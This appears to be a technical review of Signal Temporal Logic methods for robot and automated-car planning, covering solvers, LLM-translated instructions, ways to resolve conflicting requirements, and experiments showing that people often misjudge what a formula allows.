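Two methods from 2026 are meant to make exact planning faster. *Signal Temporal Logic Motion Planning via Graphs of Convex Sets* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, May 2026) combines a checklist of what the robot has done so far, including clocks for the deadlines, with a map divided into convex, obstacle-free regions. A region is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Each combination of a checklist stage and a region becomes a node in a graph, and the planner looks for the shortest path through it.

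Within each region, the robot follows a smooth curve defined by a few control points. The curve stays inside the convex hull of these points. If the control points lie in the region, the whole curve does too, and the robot can't hit an obstacle between two time steps.

Chen and colleagues compared their planner with one that joins straight segments and with a mixed-integer planner that divides time into steps. These are the solving times in seconds:

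| Task | Convex sets | Straight segments | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit two regions, avoid a third | 0.39 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Five doors with keys | 4.5 | 18.2 | 3,017 |
| Six doors with keys | 33.1 | 90.9 | stopped at 7,200 |
| Four goals, each followed by a visit to a base | 3.86 | 12.1 | 866 |
| One target from each of three pairs | 1.86 | 0.3 | stopped at 7,200 |
| Deliveries with recharging | 2.76 | 8.2 | stopped at 7,200 |
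| The same deliveries by a drone in three dimensions | 15.68 | 489 | not tested |

The older planners were faster on the simplest task, and the straight-segment planner was also faster on the paired targets. The new planner was faster on everything else. Its times exclude the time spent building the checklist and the graph, which took another 4.6 seconds for the six doors, though an engineer can reuse both if only the robot's starting point changes.

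The planner also scaled to robots with many joints. It took 10.2 seconds to plan a reaching task for a simulated humanoid with 30 joints, but Chen and colleagues fixed the pelvis in place and left out contact with the ground, so the result does not cover walking. It took 9.65 seconds to plan for a real UR-3 robot arm that had to move two items from a shelf to a conveyor belt within a minute, and the arm carried out the plan. The checklist can still grow exponentially with the number of requirements that must all hold.

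Such a planner can't correct a formula that differs from the rule stated in words, as the tasks with doors show. Chen and colleagues say that the robot may pass each door only after it has collected the matching key. But their formula uses the strong form of "until", which also requires the robot to collect every key, even for a door it never uses. The planner follows the formula as written, so if they wanted only the simpler rule, some of its paths may include unnecessary detours.

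In November, Smith and Leahy replaced the mixed-integer solver with Z3, a satisfiability solver that reasons directly about logic and arithmetic together. They tested it on teams of robots that travel between places on a map. A typical requirement is that a robot with a camera spend three of every ten time units in a blue region, over 100 time units. Robustness is measured in robots in these problems, so a score of 1 means one robot could drop out.

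Their method was 50% to 96% faster than SCIP, an open-source mixed-integer solver, but slower than Gurobi, a commercial one. It did relatively better with long time horizons and few robots. These are the results on 720 randomly generated problems:

| Solver | Found a plan | Proved that none exists | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 138 | 541 | 41 |
| Gurobi | 154 | 541 | 25 |
| SCIP | 102 | 369 | 249 |

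Three quarters of the problems had no solution, so the test mostly measured how well the solvers recognise impossible tasks. Z3 matched Gurobi at this but found 16 fewer plans. Its clearest advantage was in replanning. When Smith and Leahy blocked a route that the plan used, Z3 in most cases found a new plan in less than half the time the original had taken, while the other two solvers sometimes took far longer. In a hospital where beds often block corridors, replanning speed might matter more than the first planning time.

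The two 2026 methods solve different problems and share no benchmark. Smith and Leahy plan which robot goes where and when, but their map has no walls, speeds or curves. Chen and colleagues compute the robot's motion around stationary obstacles. Neither set of experiments includes a person walking into the robot's path. Tumova and colleagues make the broader point that synthesis assumes accurate models of the robot and its surroundings, and that such models often don't exist. A plan that satisfies the formula in the model will satisfy it on the real robot only if the model is close enough.

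### Instructions in words for a robot arm

*STeP*, which turns an instruction in everyday language into one formula for a robot arm, combines several of these techniques. A language model, GPT-5.4 in the experiments, chooses predicates such as "grasped" or "placed" from a fixed list. The formula joins conditions that must always hold, such as keeping away from a glass, with goals that have time windows, such as opening a drawer and then putting a bowl in it. The program splits the formula into one subtask per goal and attaches all the permanent conditions to each.

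For each subtask, a planner finds a collision-free path. Ten times a second, the controller looks 1.6 seconds ahead and adjusts the motion to minimize the deviation from the path plus the effort of moving, minus the smoothed robustness multiplied by a weight. Because the formula is only one term in this sum, like the penalty in a reward, the controller can break a condition slightly if that keeps the arm closer to its path. If a safety condition fails or a deadline passes, a monitor sends the language model a log with images, the arm's position and the robustness scores, and the model makes a new plan.

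Torshizi and colleagues compared *STeP* with the learned policy SmolVLA and with a version of their own system in which the language model writes a cost function instead of a formula. These are the results on the 49 simulated tasks with constraints:

| System | Completed the task | Broke a constraint | Completed it without breaking any |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 35% | 53% | 14% |
| Cost function instead of a formula | 27% | 55% | 20% |
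| *STeP* | 88% | 20% | 80% |

The comparison with the cost function is more informative than the one with SmolVLA, because *STeP* and the cost function system share most of their parts. SmolVLA works from images, while *STeP* read the exact positions of all objects from the simulator. The gap was widest on tasks that combined several kinds of constraint, where *STeP* succeeded 86% of the time and the other two systems failed every time. They also failed every task that had only timing constraints, where *STeP* succeeded 73% of the time.

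On a real tabletop, a depth camera supplied the positions and the arm used one fixed grasp for each object. *STeP* still did better than the cost-function version in all four kinds of task: avoiding an area, sorting objects, sharing the workspace and handling fragile objects. The improvement was largest for fragile objects.

The formula gave no advantage on a standard set of tasks without extra constraints, where *STeP* succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 97% for π0.5, the best of the learned policies. *STeP* did much better than the learned policies when the researchers moved the objects, because it plans a new path to wherever the objects are.

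It succeeded only 16% of the time in one test that changed the goal in the instruction. Torshizi and colleagues think the new wording led the language model to pick the wrong predicate, such as "open" instead of "turn on". If so, the arm may have followed its formula but done the wrong thing, and the monitor would have reported success.

The log helps when the world doesn't match the plan. In one test, a ketchup bottle stopped a drawer from closing. The robustness scores showed that the drawer had stopped moving while still partly open. Using these scores and a new image, the language model could infer that it had to remove the bottle first. *STeP* closed the drawer in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 4 of 20 without the log. It is weaker at meeting deadlines because its controller looks only 1.6 seconds ahead. The controller can wait if it is early but can do little to catch up if it is late.

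### Formulas for learned policies

Engineers can also train a policy using the formula's robustness as the reward, but this reward depends on the robot's past. Whether the delivery robot needs to visit the pharmacy now depends on when it was last there, which the policy can't tell from the robot's position alone. Storing the whole history makes learning impractical for long tasks, so Bozkurt and colleagues give the policy a short list of unfinished requirements with a clock for each.

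They also reward the probability of satisfying the formula instead of the average robustness. A policy that scores +2 in half of its runs and −1 in the other half violates the formula half the time, but its average robustness of 0.5 is higher than that of a policy that scores 0.1 every time. In simulation, their policies satisfied long formulas more often than policies trained on robustness.

Many hospitals will buy a robot whose policy somebody else has already trained. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* leaves such a policy unchanged and filters its actions. At each step, the policy gives a probability to every possible action, such as moving forward 20 cm or turning by 30 degrees. The method needs a backup policy whose only goal is to satisfy the formula, regardless of the main task. For each action, a program predicts what would happen if the robot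 took that action and then followed the backup policy to the end of the formula's time window. The program removes every action whose predicted run breaks the formula and scales up the probabilities of the others.

Suppose the robot must reach its charger within 60 steps, and its policy assigns a probability of 60% to moving forward, 30% to turning left and 10% to turning right. If moving forward would take the robot too far from the charger to get back in time, the program removes that action. It then rescales the other probabilities to 75% for turning left and 25% for turning right, which keeps the policy's 3-to-1 ratio between them.

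The experiments used three learned policies in a simulated house. The robot had to find a laptop, and the formula required it to visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of two others. Each policy ran 200 times with each of two backup policies:

| Policy | Found the laptop without the filter | With the first backup policy | With the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59% |
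| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99% | 95.5% |

Every run with the filter satisfied the formula, and no run without it did. This is a weak baseline, because the unfiltered policies had no information about the three regions. A fairer baseline would use the backup policy until the formula was satisfied, then switch to the learned policy. That would also satisfy the formula every time, but it is unclear which method would find the laptop more often.

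The 100% follows from a proof that assumes the robot moves exactly as the program predicts and that the backup policy can satisfy the formula from the start. The method also needs a map of the walls and large furniture, and it assumes that the surroundings don't change. If a wheel slips and every action now seems to lead to a violation, the robot follows the backup policy with no guarantee of satisfying the formula.

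The formula bans the two forbidden regions for only the first 180 steps, but a run could last up to 500. After step 180 the filter switches off, so a robot still looking for the laptop could drive through a forbidden region without violating the formula, and the success rate wouldn't show it.

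## What happens when requirements cannot all be met

A hospital's rules can be compatible on paper and still be impossible to follow in a particular corridor. Suppose the delivery robot has to reach a ward at the end of a 27 m corridor within 24 seconds. Its top speed is 1.2 m/s. A nurse is standing beside its path, and the robot is within 1.5 m of her for about 3 m. With p for the distance the robot has travelled, the requirements are:

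F[0,24](p ≥ 27) ∧ G[0,24](d ≥ 1.5 or v ≤ 0.5)

Not counting braking, the robot needs 20 seconds to cover the 24 m where it is not near the nurse and 6 seconds to pass her at 0.5 m/s. The total is 26 seconds, so no motion satisfies the formula. The tableau of Melani and colleagues would not detect this, because the two rules conflict only when a slow robot meets a nurse in a long corridor.

The word "and" gives both requirements equal standing, so the formula does not specify which one should take priority. Unless someone has set a priority elsewhere, the planner reports no solution and the robot falls back on a default, often stopping. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) points out that stopping can also be dangerous, citing reports of robotaxis that blocked ambulances in San Francisco and Austin.

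### The smallest total relaxation

One way to decide is to relax the requirements as little as possible. Robustness measures how far a motion breaks a formula, so a planner can allow each requirement φᵢ a shortfall δᵢ and minimise the sum:

minimise δ₁ + … + δ_N, subject to ρ(φᵢ, 0) ≥ −δᵢ and δᵢ ≥ 0

For the slowing rule, a shortfall of δ₁ relaxes both thresholds, so the robot must be at least 1.5 − δ₁ metres away or move at no more than 0.5 + δ₁ m/s. For the deadline, δ₂ is the distance in metres the robot still has to cover when time runs out.

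If the robot fully obeys the slowing rule, it is 2.4 m short of the ward after 24 seconds. To arrive on time, it needs a δ₁ of 0.21, which lets it pass the nurse at 0.71 m/s and start slowing only 1.29 m from her. Because 0.21 is less than 2.4, and partly relaxing both requirements would give a total above 0.21, only the slowing rule is relaxed.

But this sum adds metres to a number that stands for both metres and metres per second, so changing a unit can reverse the decision. If the robot's map gives p in kilometres, the robot is only 0.0024 km short, and minimising the total now makes it slow down properly and arrive two seconds late.

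*Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that uses relaxation to help engineers debug a specification before deployment. When no plan exists, the program finds a small set of conflicting conditions, traces them back to the formula and suggests new numbers, which the engineer can reject. In one example, two cars start from rest, each 1 m from the centre of a crossing. The first accelerates at 2 m/s². The second must accelerate at between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s², and the two must never both be within 0.5 m of the centre. The second car can cross after the first only if its minimum acceleration drops to just under 0.67 m/s², and can cross before it only if its maximum rises to 6 m/s².

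Ghosh and colleagues also consider tightening the assumptions about the surroundings. For the hospital, that could mean assuming that nobody stands in the corridor. The formula would then have a solution, but the assumption would be false because the nurse would still be standing there.

### A strict ranking

Ranking the rules by importance avoids adding unlike quantities. The planner gives each rule a score, which is zero if the motion satisfies the rule and otherwise the size of the violation. It lists the scores from the most important rule to the least and compares two lists in lexicographic order, which means by the first entry that differs, as with words in a dictionary.

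If slowing ranks first, obeying it in full gives violations of (0, 2.4), and passing at 0.71 m/s gives (0.21, 0). The planner chooses to obey it in full, and would do so even if the robot arrived an hour late. If the delivery ranks first, the violations become (2.4, 0) and (0, 0.21), and the robot passes at 0.71 m/s. Using kilometres would not change either choice, because the planner never compares one rule's violation with another's.

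*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) ranks 12 STL rules for an automated car. The car's physical limits come first, avoiding collisions second and making way for ambulances third. Keeping to the lane is sixth, and keeping to the schedule is last.

They point out that a strict ranking overreacts to tiny differences. A motion with costs (3.005, 100) beats one with costs (3.006, 2), although the difference on the higher rule is negligible and the one on the lower rule is large. They therefore sort each rule's violations into levels and treat violations at the same level as equal. This also lets them combine all the costs into one number. In their example of a car overtaking a broken-down vehicle, the score is:

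32 × collision level + 4 × progress level + lane level

The progress level goes up to 6 and the lane level up to 3. Together they contribute at most 27, so they can never outweigh a collision. With a limited number of levels, a strict ranking is therefore a weighted sum whose weights follow from that number and the order of the rules.

The choice of levels can matter as much as the order. In the main experiments, collisions had only one level above zero, so scraping a parked car counted the same as hitting a person at full speed. Once a crash is unavoidable, a collision rule like this does not favour braking, and the lower-ranked rules determine the speed of impact. Halder and colleagues note that other levels are possible.

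The planner was tested on 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic scenes for testing motion planners. The baseline optimised one rule at a time and kept the results for the higher rules fixed. It found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. Each stage has at least one solution, the motion from the stage before, but the baseline missed it because it drew random samples and discarded any that made a higher rule worse. In the remaining scenarios, the two methods gave almost equally good motions, but the baseline took 4.9 seconds on average and the new planner took 0.38. That is still almost twice the 0.2 seconds between planning steps.

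In one scene, the car waited to turn left at a busy junction. It moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in. Halder and colleagues describe the car as moving right, but the ambulance rule, as printed, requires it to move left. Either that description is wrong or the car broke the ambulance rule, its third most important.

### Rankings with gaps

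Work on ranked rules for automated driving owes much to *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), in which Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the company nuTonomy developed such rules for self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with a ranking, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Each rule has a measure of how badly it is broken. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly.

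Suppose the hospital ranks avoiding collisions above everything else but doesn't rank slowing against delivery. Passing the nurse at 0.5 m/s and arriving late is neither better nor worse than passing at 0.71 m/s and arriving on time. The rulebook allows both, and the manufacturer chooses between them. It excludes only motions that are worse than another on one count and no better on the other, such as passing at 0.8 m/s and arriving late anyway.

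Censi and colleagues see these gaps as useful, since regulators can fix the essentials and leave the details to manufacturers. But they say that priorities involving safety and liability should be decided through public debate rather than by engineers. In one of their planning experiments, a car travelling at 9.5 m/s suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and cannot stop in time. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and hits the vehicle there more slowly. If avoiding collisions that are its own fault takes priority, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving on the wrong side at a higher speed.

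*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) sorts rules into ranked classes, so that every rule has a rank relative to every other. When two motions break rules of the same class, the planner chooses the motion whose largest violation is smaller. If the slowing and delivery rules were in one class, the planner would again have to compare metres with metres per second.

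### Weights inside the formula

Weighted STL attaches numbers to the operators. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) uses weights on "and" and "always" to express how important each requirement or instant is, and weights on "or" and "eventually" to express which alternative is preferable. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, define the weighted score r of "and" as:

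r(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) = min(w₁ · r(φ₁), w₂ · r(φ₂))

A planner that maximises this score makes the weighted violations equal. With equal weights, the robot breaks both requirements by 0.18. It passes the nurse at 0.68 m/s and is 18 cm short of the ward at the deadline. If the slowing rule has ten times the weight, the violations become 0.1 and 1.0, so the robot passes at 0.6 m/s and is a metre short. With a weight of 100, it passes at 0.52 m/s, but no finite weight makes it obey the slowing rule completely.

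Positive weights never change the sign of a score, so a motion that violates the formula can't score higher than one that satisfies it. This is useful for adapting a car to its owner's taste. But when requirements conflict, every motion violates the formula, and the guarantee doesn't help to choose among them.

The effect of a weight also reverses when the margins go from positive to negative. Suppose the robot satisfies two requirements with margins of 0.1 and 0.5. A weight of 10 on the first turns these into 1 and 0.5, so the planner works on improving the second. A high weight on slowing therefore gives it less priority in planning while the robot obeys both rules, but more priority once the robot breaks both.

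Karagulle and colleagues learned the weights from people's choices because, they say, end users find weights hard to interpret. For each of two traffic situations, eight people compared 50 pairs of simulated drives. The learned weights correctly predicted 77% of the stop-sign choices held back for testing and 91% of those for a pedestrian crossing. But every drive obeyed the traffic rules, so the choices don't show which rule people would rather see broken.

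### The trade-off curve

These are the motions that the methods choose in the corridor:

| Method | Speed beside the nurse (m/s) | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total relaxation, p in metres | 0.71 | on time |
| Smallest total relaxation, p in kilometres | 0.50 | 2.0 s late |
| Slowing ranked first | 0.50 | 2.0 s late |
| Delivery ranked first | 0.71 | on time |
| Equal weights | 0.68 | 0.2 s late |
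| Ten times the weight on slowing | 0.60 | 0.8 s late |

They all lie on one trade-off curve, or Pareto front, on which the robot cannot pass more slowly without arriving later. The curve bends sharply. Passing at 0.6 instead of 0.5 m/s saves 1.2 of the two seconds, and saving the remaining 0.8 seconds requires going another 0.11 m/s faster. A ward manager who saw the curve might choose a point in the middle, or decide that two seconds don't matter.

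In a March 2026 study, Wu and Lyu combine minimal relaxation with such a curve. They divide the rules into negotiable and non-negotiable ones, and their program finds the smallest total relaxation of the negotiable rules. Several motions often share that minimum, so the program looks for motions with the same or a somewhat larger total and compares the risk each poses to every other road user. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity and by that road user's vulnerability. The program discards a motion if another poses no more risk to any road user and less risk to at least one. From the rest, it picks the motion closest to what the car would otherwise have done.

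They tried this in two simulated scenes. In one, a car approaches a junction with an ambulance behind it when a pedestrian steps out, and parked vehicles leave no room to pull over. The selected motion is a gradual left turn with gentle braking. The rejected motions include an abrupt stop in the pedestrian's path, which also risks a crash with the ambulance.

In the other scene, a car is waiting at a red light when an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind. Under the baseline, which uses minimal relaxation alone, the car edges into the emergency lane, where it isn't allowed. With the second stage, it accelerates and moves further into the lane, out of the vehicle's way. The larger breach of the rules was the safer response. Wu and Lyu show individual manoeuvres and give no collision rates, so the scenes illustrate the problem with minimal relaxation but don't show how often the second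 stage would help.

Several choices in the set-up deserve scrutiny. Staying on the drivable surface was mandatory, but keeping 2 m from the pedestrian was negotiable. The total relaxation could exceed the minimum by 4, enough to cancel the safe distances from both the pedestrian and the ambulance. Severity also grows with the mass of the other party. If the program scales all severities by the same maximum, hitting a 5,000 kg ambulance counts as almost six times as severe as hitting a 70 kg pedestrian at the same relative speed, even after the adjustment for vulnerability. This imbalance doesn't affect which motions the program discards, because the program doesn't add the risks together, but it would mislead a reviewer who compared the two numbers.

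In a September follow-up, *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair*, Wu and Lyu (2026) set a separate limit on how far each rule can be relaxed. In a similar junction scene, a car that braked by default collided with the ambulance, and one that used minimal relaxation nearly hit the pedestrian. A car using the trade-off method steered out of its lane and avoided both. Ranking lane-keeping as the lowest priority might have had the same result, but Wu and Lyu did not test this.

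Mapping the trade-offs is slow. With the finest grid, it took 2.7 seconds for the junction and 44.8 seconds for a motorway scene with more road users, both much longer than the simulation's time step of 0.1 seconds. The program also estimated each collision probability from only ten simulated futures, so a collision with a true probability of 5% would appear in none of them about 60% of the time.

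If a plan passes 59 fresh simulated futures, the September method can certify with 95% confidence that the plan breaks a rule in at most 5% of cases. But this guarantee doesn't cover plans the car makes when the rules conflict.

### Rankings and numbers under review

The best argument for ranking requirements is that people can object to a ranking without understanding units or optimisation. A nurse can read "delivery before slowing" and say that it is wrong. In *ScenicRules*, a set of tests for automated driving, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret this as ranking passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. Few people would approve that ranking if they saw it in writing.

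Long rankings are harder to review. Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules in practice and estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs. Sorting them into a dozen groups, as they suggest, leaves 66 pairs of groups, few enough for a committee to discuss.

The result of a ranking also depends on numbers that the ranking does not show. Chang and colleagues can measure breaches of the safe distance between vehicles by the worst moment or by the sum of all breaches, and the choice can change which drive comes out best under the same ranking. Halder and colleagues tuned the range of violations for most of their rules by hand and give the values only in their source code, so a reviewer who approved the order of the 12 rules would not have seen those values.

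Critics have a stronger case for the same complaint against weights and relaxation costs, because these numbers decide which rule is relaxed. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025) gives the example of a shopping trip in which buying bread from a bakery instead of the supermarket carries a penalty of 5 points, buying ice cream from another shop 7, and going without ice cream 12. A shopper can say whether they would rather skip the ice cream, but can hardly say whether the penalty for skipping it should be 12 points or 11.

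Wu and Lyu argue the main objection to fixed rankings, which is that they prevent trade-offs that depend on the situation. Putting slowing near people first makes sense when the robot carries linen, but is harder to defend when a bleeding patient needs blood and the robot could save a minute by passing people at 0.55 m/s. Halder and colleagues reply that weights also depend heavily on the situation, and are harder to tune. The hospital could use a separate ranking for emergencies, but someone has to foresee each situation that needs one.

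A sensible-looking priority order can also fail because of how people react. In an example from *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), a car approaches pedestrians on a pavement. If it slows down, they may think it is giving way and step into the road. A planner that gives top priority to slowing down near people, without predicting how they will respond, could make a collision more likely.

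For the hospital, a short ranking works better for priorities that nobody should trade away, such as not hitting people. Where the staff would accept some exchange, such as between two seconds and about 0.2 m/s, a trade-off curve gives them more to discuss than a ranking or a weight. Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automatic check approve each deliberate violation, with a fail-safe manoeuvre if approval doesn't come. A ward manager can't review a plan while a robot is halfway down a corridor with 24 seconds to reach the ward, so the staff have to discuss the trade-offs in advance.

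## Experiments on whether people can check a formula

Discussing a rule in advance helps only if the staff can tell what it allows. Two experiments have tested whether people can tell what an STL formula allows, and participants made many mistakes in both. People did better in studies of related languages, but the tasks were easier.

### Claims of interpretability

Before running their experiment, Siu and colleagues checked how other researchers had supported the claim that people can interpret formulas. They searched Web of Science, a database of research papers, for work from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 results, 25 made the claim. Three of the 25 cited social-science research in support, but none used it in its method. None involved asking anyone except its authors to interpret a formula.

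One search of one database misses papers that make the claim in other words. None of the 25 papers tested the claim on people. If they are typical, at most about one in nine such papers did, with 95% confidence.

According to Siu and colleagues, researchers who call a formula interpretable seem to mean that its numbers have a meaning and that it isn't too long. They quote this formula, which a program had learned from data:

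(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃)

φ₁ = G[470,491](z < 1.69), φ₂ = G[473,490](v_y ≥ 3.31), φ₃ = F[473,491](y < 10.54)

Every number in the formula is a time or a limit on a named signal, and a patient reader could put it into words. It is much harder to tell which motions the formula permits and whether any of them are dangerous.

Researchers still claim that people can understand STL formulas. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) describes a program that learns STL formulas from mobile-network data and says that network operators can "validate, understand, and act upon" them, but its supporting results are about how accurate, short and varied the formulas are. Melani and colleagues call STL intuitive, but also say that translating requirements into it takes significant skill in formal methods. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured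 Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) is more cautious and says that, without such expertise, it is hard to tell whether a formula matches the intended meaning.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues tested 62 adults. They recruited members of the public from a volunteer pool, and experts by writing to formal-methods research groups other than their own. Each participant saw maps of a capture-the-flag game played on a grid, each with a specification for the blue team. To win, the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved.

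For each specification, participants chose one of three answers:

- It is valid, because blue wins with every plan that satisfies it.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because blue can satisfy it and still lose.

A specification for the delivery robot shows what makes this difficult. Suppose the hospital wants the robot to reach a ward within a minute without ever coming within half a metre of anybody, and an engineer writes:

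F[0,60] ward ∧ G[0,30](d ≥ 0.5)

The third answer is correct. After 30 seconds the formula no longer limits the distance, so the robot could brush past a patient at second 40 and still satisfy it. But a reviewer who imagines the robot keeping its distance all the way to the ward will find that this motion satisfies the formula, and may approve the formula.

Each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from a set of 60, and rated their confidence in each answer. The specifications contained between 17 and 49 symbols. Some appeared as ordinary formulas, some as indented English text with one condition per line, and some as decision trees. Everyone first read an explanation of the notation and answered practice questions with feedback.

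On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, and answering "valid" every time would give about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the text. Unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem, because the text version replaced them all with English words. The length and nesting of a specification had no significant effect either. Accuracy fell slightly as specifications became more complex, but all of them were short compared with what most mobile robots need.

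### Approving faulty specifications

Participants were right much more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true when a specification allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, and suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Such a plan shows that the specification permits a good outcome, but not that it rules out bad ones.

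In a safety review, approving a faulty specification is more dangerous than rejecting a sound one. Suppose a reviewer approves eight out of ten sound specifications and seven out of ten faulty ones. If half of all specifications are sound, the reviewer's approval raises the probability that a specification is sound from 50% to only 53%.

If most members of a committee make the same mistake, a majority vote would approve the faulty specification. It would be safer to let any member block a specification by describing one harmful motion that it allows. A monitor can confirm that the motion satisfies the formula, so the other members don't have to take this on trust.

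Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and scores varied widely among the most familiar. The researchers had lowered some participants' self-ratings of familiarity because a few had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic, which left 13 people with a rating of at least 4 out of 5.

These 13 were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. With only 13 experts, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, so experts may still be able to tell when they are wrong. Even so, the result gives a hospital reason not to accept a specification just because an expert feels sure about it.

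Siu and colleagues suggest that the experts' results reflect the work they usually do. People who work with formal methods usually write formulas or build programs that learn them, and seldom check by hand what a formula allows. Practice in finding ways to break rules, such as auditors get, might prepare them better.

### Building example paths

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, including Siu, tested whether people would judge a specification better if they first had to build motions that satisfied it. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications for another grid game as valid or invalid. In the game, a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary opponent.

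The specifications were longer than before, with 43 to 97 symbols. Hurley and colleagues didn't translate them into English, because earlier research had found that people reading rules in English often interpret them out of everyday habit when they should apply logic.

One group just gave an answer. The other two first had to steer the robot along example paths. To answer "valid", they had to submit three paths that satisfied the specification and won, but to answer "invalid", they needed only one that satisfied it and lost. For one of these two groups, a monitor rejected any path that broke the specification, while the other got no feedback.

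| Group | Correct answers | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 20 |
| Paths without feedback | 66% | 36 |
| Paths checked by a monitor | 67% | 40 |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. Building paths roughly doubled the time taken without a clear benefit. Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy between 60% and 70% unacceptable for most practical uses.

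The groups were small, with about 15 people each after the researchers excluded eight who had given up. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the true effect of checked paths could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 16. Checked paths might therefore be a useful improvement, but not enough to make most people reliable reviewers.

Many participants also misjudged individual paths. In the group without feedback, 34% of the submitted paths broke the specification, although the instructions required every path to satisfy it. Some paths missed a time limit by one step, while others left whole parts of the formula unsatisfied. In the other group, the monitor rejected 108 of 506 paths, or 21%.

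The paths from the group without feedback also show that examples can mislead people. People who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely to have submitted paths that satisfied it than people who rightly rejected it. Those who approved it had often understood the formula well enough to build winning paths, but three winning paths don't show that every other path the formula allows also wins. Some of those who rejected it had apparently found a losing path that the specification did not allow, so they gave the right answer for the wrong reason.

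One participant had a better method, which was falsification by hand. They imagined that the robot was trying to get caught and looked for a way it could do so without breaking the specification. If they found none, they checked whether the robot could fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, and testing whether lawyers or forensic accountants are better at it than formal-methods experts.

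### Comparing the two experiments

Scores rose from 45% in 2023 to an average of 65% over all three groups in 2024, but this doesn't mean that people had become better at checking formulas. Guessing gives 33% with the three answers offered in 2023 and 50% with the two offered in 2024. If participants knew some answers and guessed evenly on the rest, they knew about 18% of the answers in 2023 and 30% in 2024. This correction is rough because participants in 2023 leaned towards "valid" rather than guessing evenly.

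Other differences affect the comparison. In 2023, a participant who saw that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit. The 2024 average leaves out people who gave up, which probably raised it. The games, the instructions and the length of the formulas also differed.

Several effects from 2023 did not recur:

- **Approval of faulty specifications.** In 2024, accuracy did not depend significantly on whether a specification was valid. The procedure may have hidden the bias in two of the groups, since approving a specification took three paths and rejecting it took only one. That doesn't explain the result for people who only answered, but there were few of them.
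- **Familiarity with formal methods.** This had no significant effect in 2024, but Hurley and colleagues had only seven participants who rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5.
- **Education.** It was a significant factor in the main analysis in 2023, though not in a simpler follow-up test. It was not significant in 2024.

The 2024 test was also too short to distinguish good reviewers from bad ones. If every participant had a 65% chance of getting each of the ten questions right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points in their scores, and the actual standard deviation was 15. In 2023, with 30 questions, luck would have produced a standard deviation of about 9 points. The actual one was 20, so those participants differed in skill or effort.

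The finding about confidence held up better. None of the three groups was significantly more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. People with more experience in science and engineering were more confident, and this link was stronger for wrong answers than for right ones.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of either experiment in 2025 or 2026. Both come from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, so a replication by another group would be especially valuable.

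### Misreadings of linear temporal logic

The STL experiments show how often people were wrong, but not which parts of a formula they misunderstood. The best evidence about these misunderstandings comes from linear temporal logic, an older language without time windows or thresholds. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) report four surveys of people who had learned this logic. The project began after two of the researchers heard a roboticist make a mistake while explaining the logic in a talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed the mistake, though some of the audience knew the logic.

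The researchers used a survey of 90 students to find questions that exposed misunderstandings. They then put these questions to 57 students, 29 researchers and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. These are the shares of wrong answers:

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

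Reading formulas was easier than writing them, which is encouraging for reviewers, who mainly read. But the formulas were short and described a few lights or the parts of a toy-like locomotive, and researchers still misread about one in seven.

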